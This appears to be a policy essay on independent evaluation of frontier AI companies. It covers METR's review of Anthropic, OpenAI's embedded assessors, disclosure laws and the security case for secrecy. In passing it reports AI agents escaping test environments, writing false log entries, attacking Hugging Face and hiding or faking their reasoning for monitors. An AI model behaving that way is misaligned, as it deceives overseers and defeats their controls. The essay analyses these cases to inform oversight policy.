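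Having an outsider interpret the data also helped. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can write code much faster and still wait just as long for a training run, or test many more ideas without finding one that works.

### One report in two versions

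In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

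The public sentence fairly stated what Anthropic thought most likely, but it omitted how close the judgment was and that the company thought it might be wrong. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani reported METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Such a threshold is meant to alert people before the danger is serious, yet anyone who read only the public report in August would have had little reason to suspect that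 Anthropic might be past it.

Anthropic had already estimated the speed-up and written down the doubts. METR's contribution was to tell people outside the company, much as the Drell panel had done with old warnings about nuclear weapons. METR's review came out 16 weeks after the date of the models it discussed, a long time at a company whose models may be improving at twice the old rate.

The gap between the two versions is also evidence about risk reports that no outsider has checked. Anthropic knew that METR would read both versions, and the public one was still more reassuring. Companies that don't expect an outsider to check their reports have less reason to word them carefully, though one example can't show how often public versions are more reassuring than private ones.

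### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. For this report, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, which is much broader than the narrow redactions it described in October. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

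Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic's reason has some merit on safety grounds. If the evidence showed how to speed up AI research, publishing it could have helped every rival move faster, and Amodei had just argued that the whole industry was moving too fast. But the same facts are commercially valuable, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers cannot tell which consideration led to a particular cut. METR had called Anthropic's small redactions reasonable in 2025. This time it reported the company's explanation without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely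 on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

That reliance matters more because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Even the test scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so an independent statistician might well have reached a different answer. But only Anthropic's employees and a few people at METR could see the evidence, so nobody else could attempt or repeat the analysis. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the October terms that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

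Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, listed the redactions and METR's limited access among the report's important limitations, but still considered the main finding significant. That seems right. METR's broad conclusion is credible because McCandlish agreed with much of it and Anthropic's own private estimate was close to two. The 80% is the weakest part for an outside reader because it depends on how METR weighed evidence it could not show.

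### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Its own findings |
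| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity | Problems that arise during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Each team has a narrower task than a general inspection of the company, but some will see things that outsiders rarely see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their makers' control, and whether models have tried to undermine it when used internally. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

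Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company had listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for outside assessors. A delay is easy to justify when a report describes a hole in a safeguard that criminals could use, but harder when an evaluator finds that a company's public account of its models is too reassuring, because that finding gives attackers nothing to exploit. METR published a week after its staff finished at Anthropic.

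*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company hold back a worried employee's testimony when no document supports it.

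Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or declined.

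The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The public has no other way to learn about these models, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one. OpenAI may be concerned that such results would reveal what it is building. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so at least one body outside the company's management can read what Transluce can't publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic would have been easier to trust if a second group had checked the hidden evidence in the same way.

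### Complaints about OpenAI's limits

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers said the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

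Von Arx said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." The Hugging Face attack supports her point, because some OpenAI employees had seen warning signs that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about. An evaluator with only transcripts and model versions could have found the agents' misbehavior, but not the company's failure to pass the warnings along. Someone who read staff discussions or talked to employees at lunch might have found both. Segrè similarly discovered the danger at Oak Ridge by walking through the plant.

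OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That could be true even if access to employees is limited. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thought it did not meet Altman's commitment.

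Starting small limits the risk of theft. METR's *Updates* mention that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and, in a separate incident, systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators use company equipment on the premises, so letting them talk to people working nearby would probably add little risk.

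### How independent are the evaluators?

In September, before METR had published anything about Anthropic's pace, Gyges (2026) made the sharpest attack on the whole arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges argued that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and present only for as long as Anthropic wants it there.

METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the companies' main product. It also received ten million dollars through a RAND programme whose funder, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that the money was always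 likely to end up at METR, but conceded that this could not be proved.

METR's publications since then are evidence against the charge that it would be lenient with its friends. In the month Anthropic planned to sell shares, METR said that the company's public report understated the speed-up and that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. It also told readers how much Anthropic had cut. METR doesn't seem to need the free tokens to survive, since by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But even with that money, it can't see anything without permission.

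These disagreements were fairly comfortable, though, because METR and Anthropic both thought the risk of catastrophe was low, so METR never had to tell the company to stop doing something profitable. Nobody yet knows how either side would behave if METR had to. Friendship with a company's researchers is also more likely to affect which questions evaluators think of than whether they report what they find. Like the former weapons designers on the government's panels, METR's staff may therefore share blind spots with the researchers they examine.

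Choosing different kinds of evaluator would help with that, but the evaluators with the best access are similar to one another. METR now works inside both companies, and Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI for some time. Goodfire is even less independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Accenture and SecureBio have different backgrounds, but Anthropic gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

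The complaint about numbers is partly right. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands. Two and a half people could read only a small fraction of what such a company produces, so they are a poor defence against a flaw that nobody inside has noticed. They are better at checking whether a company's statements match its own records, which takes a few skilled people with the right documents. Small teams can also find technical faults, and outside testers have found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

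Gyges's last objection is the hardest to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiner, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR also can't order Anthropic to do anything, whereas a regulator can punish a bank. After the Hugging Face inquiry, METR's investigators had already admitted that concern about future invitations influenced some of their drafting.

The evaluators' main protection is publicity. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, the public would hear of it, and Apollo and Transluce have secured the right to describe the limits on their work. But a company can restrict evaluators less visibly, such as by declining requests one at a time or offering a narrower task the next year. Altman had already scaled back his September promise by November, and the only penalty was criticism. Gyges prefers government-imposed oversight because a company can't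 opt out of it.

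## Laws and proposals to widen review, and the security case against them

According to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted in late November 2026 that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors.

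Some of them want companies to keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders only products built on those models for fields such as science, mathematics and business. Criminals then could not rent the full model. Others think companies should stop training new models entirely. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first and release the models anyway.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release." Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow time for more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

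The incidents of 2026 support Anthropic's statement. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that companies often run internal models without safeguards and before much safety testing. In January 2025, METR had warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that thieves could steal an unreleased model, staff could misuse it, or it could be misaligned. It therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, not just before release.

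Keeping a model internal stops customers from misusing it, which matters a great deal if the model can break into computers. But the model could still harm the company, and the public, which noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy, has no chance to find flaws in it. A company that keeps its best models to itself therefore needs outside reviewers more than a company that releases them.

### Proposals for opening up the companies

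Kokotajlo wants companies to give up secrecy about what their internal models can do. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he proposes voluntary commitments and government rules that would take effect once a company's models reach certain test scores. The company would publish its best internal results on every ability of interest. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, keep it up to date, and invite comments. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission.

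He also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to have access to every model the company still uses internally. They would send requests to the company's servers under heavy monitoring, so the weights would never leave. If each researcher had a one-in-10,000 chance of noticing an obscure flaw, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 63%. A team of 50 would have a 0.5% chance. But people with permission to look may not do so, as OpenSSL showed, and Kokotajlo doesn't say who would pay the researchers. The researchers would also have only black-box access, while the auditors in the sandbagging game made progress only when they could train the models.

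Outsiders already find flaws in released models without an invitation, but they may have nowhere to report them. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI lags far behind software security in this respect. Companies' terms of use can forbid the very tests that would expose a flaw, so a researcher risks losing an account or facing a lawsuit. The paper proposes three remedies:

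- a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for testers
- company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith
- a shared system that passes each report to every company it might concern

The shared system could be especially useful because different companies' models often fail in the same way, as Gray Swan's contest showed. But maintainers of open-source software already receive more reports than they can handle, and AI companies might face the same problem. None of this would help with a model that outsiders cannot use.

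METR's July 2026 proposal addresses secrecy about incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of cases where agents defy their users' intentions, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such cases across the major developers, including escapes from test environments and attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

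An investigation would first establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the company's planned fix would remove it. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR also suggests retraining models without parts of the data to see whether the behavior disappears.

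All this could take weeks or months, so METR would allow a shorter first inquiry to give the public basic facts. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was one of these shorter inquiries. METR also wants outsiders to assess companies' internal use of AI at regular intervals, as it did in its *Frontier Risk Report*, so that the public doesn't have to wait for an incident.

### The rules in late 2026

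Four sets of rules now affect how much frontier AI companies reveal:

| Rule | Who it covers | Main demands | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports to the state | In force since 1 January 2026 |
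| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | Similar documents and incident reports, plus filings with a new state office | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed its safety chapter | Outside evaluation before release, with exceptions | The underlying law has applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
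| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI | An external auditor, internal controls and a board committee | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

Neither state law requires a company to give outside evaluators access. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators and report how far they were involved in assessing a new model, but it can report that they were not involved. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes if it says what kind of material it removed and why.

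SB 53 covers some internal models by requiring large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company writes these summaries, and the public can't read them. METR's work at Anthropic showed that a company's own summary can be more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life, but it defines such incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face met neither condition,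 although the agents' false log entries make that less clear.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. It doesn't protect the public criticism that Kokotajlo wants. Such protection could still matter. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. Duball also describes a class-action lawsuit over the attack. If it proceeds, the plaintiffs may be able to demand records about OpenAI's response, which the outside investigation did not cover.

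New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law. They replaced a threshold based on computing power with one based on revenue, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. If the office interprets its powers broadly, New York could strengthen outside review without another vote in the legislature.

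The European Union's code goes further on outside review. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models before release. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. After release, they must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with fewer safeguards.

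The code also contains much of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues want. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators respect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the European Union's AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. The act covers models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside it.

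### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised to adopt strong internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls were effective, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord left open the possibility of making these steps law. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

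The accord initially had no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to try to hold a first board committee meeting by then. But they set no date for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

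The task force told companies in October to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can pressure companies that want good relations with the government, but it cannot fine them for failing to report.

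An auditor who checks controls may also miss flaws in the model itself. A company's monitoring, alarms and written procedures could all work as described and still fail to detect the model's misbehavior. How useful the audits are will depend largely on whether auditors may run internal models and publish their findings. Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing agreements with embedded evaluators show how widely such terms can vary.

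### Could federal law override the states?

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the order's goal as a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order doesn't cancel any state law; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

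A House draft bill from June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft reported in September combined a similar override with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

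By early December the leading proposals had changed direction. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and have them test models before internal use as well as before release.
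- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to evaluate it.
- The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would do the most to detect dangerous flaws, because it would cover models that are never released and the company could not dismiss the evaluators. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, by which time companies may have trained several more generations of models. State laws remain in force for now, but Congress has passed none of the three bills, and Trump opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the accord.

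### The security case for secrecy

The most serious danger is the theft of a model's weights. A thief can run a stolen copy without the filters, monitoring or account bans that restrict customers, and the developer can't take it back. If the model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems, a single theft could cause more harm than many of the flaws that extra reviewers would have caught. Vetting helps, but the spies Fuchs and Hall had both passed the security checks at Los Alamos.

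Adding reviewers raises the chance of a leak as well as the chance of finding a flaw. If each of Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of leaking their access, through carelessness or intent, the annual chance of at least one leak is 63%. With 50 reviewers, it is 0.5%. These are the same odds as for finding the obscure flaw, so a company has to compare what it would lose from a leak with what it would gain from the discovery.

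Openness can also leave a careful company less time for safety work. Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that a developer ahead of its rivals can adopt safety measures that slow it down or make its system less capable without losing its lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead and needs four months to fix a flaw. If its publications have let rivals cut the lead to two months, fixing the flaw would put it behind. In the worst case, no developer could win the race while using any safety method that takes extra time. Bostrom thought publishing source code and scientific results could increase this danger, and publishing capabilities might too.

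Advocates of openness often point to software, where researchers routinely publish vulnerabilities after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that this practice suits AI. Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on factors such as whether attackers would soon have made the same discovery, whether they can use it, and whether defenders have a good fix. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders more, because others may find the same bug and the maker can send a repair to every user. The same may not be true of knowledge about AI. If a paper shows how to make a model write persuasive frauds or help with a biological weapon, nobody can send people a repair that protects them from deception or disease.

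Even in software, the case for openness is weaker than it was in 2020. AI finds vulnerabilities much faster than maintainers fix them, so a published flaw may stay unfixed for longer. That strengthens the case for delaying public disclosure, though it doesn't justify hiding a flaw from the people who could fix it.

### Reviewers as targets

METR's experience in 2026 shows how reviewers create new ways for attackers to get in. In one of the two incidents that METR (2026) describes in detail, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server in March. An AI-written program was supposed to require a login, but a fault silently turned off the check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its access key to public models, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credits. METR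 was slow to notice because its own tests use huge amounts of computing, and because the developer had given it the credits for free, without a spending limit.

In May, METR learned that hackers had targeted it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to hold only material from public models, but it also contained some data from more sensitive ones. The attackers probed that part of the site but, as far as METR can tell, did not find the fault.

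An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR, which took the database offline and paid a reward. METR, itself a reviewer with dozens of capable staff, had already taken the site down once because of the attack, then put it back without noticing the flaw.

The researcher whose key was stolen had no access to private models, because METR separates such access from its other work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also lists physical security keys, approved devices and limits on which transcripts each researcher can read. These precautions worked in March, but the stray data in May shows that they can fail. METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public services onto separate systems.

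### Which secrets security justifies

Kokotajlo accepts that his proposals would let some bad actors learn things sooner. He replies that China's government will probably know what American companies are doing through spying and hacking, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Secrecy would then keep information from the American public but not from a rival. This argument is reasonable for a model's existence or test scores, but weak for its weights. It also doesn't apply to criminals, who lack a state's spies, and it weakens if companies improve their security.

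A better reply to the security case is that reviewers can examine a model without possessing it. A company can revoke a stolen access key, as METR's partner could in March, but it can't revoke stolen weights. Ten thousand people could use a monitored version of the model with its most dangerous abilities blocked, while a few vetted specialists inspected the weights on the company's computers. A leak from the larger group would usually do limited damage. In March 2025, METR had similarly recommended that the American government combine outside oversight of the largest projects with stronger information security for the most capable models.

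Bostrom's argument is also compatible with much of what reviewers want. He thought openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was probably beneficial, because neither helps a rival build a more capable system. But safety information can be hard to separate from information that helps rivals. METR's evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic mattered for safety, but the company said that much of it could also have helped rivals. In such cases, a second vetted group could check the evidence without giving rivals anything.

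Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies most strongly to methods of misuse and to flaws in models whose weights are already public. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can often fix a flaw for every user at once, which is easier than getting millions of people to update their software. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic model in about a day. A report that a model flatters its users, or that a company's safety claims are too confident, is also of little use to an attacker.

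Applied to the kinds of secrecy that AI companies practise, these arguments lead to different answers:

| What a company keeps secret | Reason to keep it from the public | Reason to keep it from vetted reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a dangerous model | Strong: theft is irreversible | Weak, if they inspect the weights on the company's computers |
| Training methods | Fairly strong: rivals could copy them | Moderate, if the reviewers also work for rivals |
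| A model's existence and general abilities | Weak after a short delay, though it may encourage rivals | Very weak |
| Test results and safety arguments | Strong only for details that would help someone misuse the model or evade monitoring | Very weak |
| Incidents | Strong until the company or its suppliers fix the hole | Very weak |

Commercial secrecy covers much more than security requires. A company may have good business reasons to hide how fast its research is going or how often its agents misbehave, but it should not present these as security reasons. If the company allows it, an outside reviewer who has seen the unredacted report can tell readers which redactions protect the public and which protect only the company.

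Disclosure rules are easiest to set for incidents, because the security reason for keeping them secret is temporary. Once developers have fixed the flaw that an agent exploited, a description of it is of little use to an attacker, but other companies can still use it to check whether their own agents have done the same. The EU code's limit of 30 business days allows time for most repairs while preventing a company from hiding an embarrassing result. It applies to evaluators' findings about models on the market, and no rule now in force sets a comparable limit for models that a company keeps to itself.
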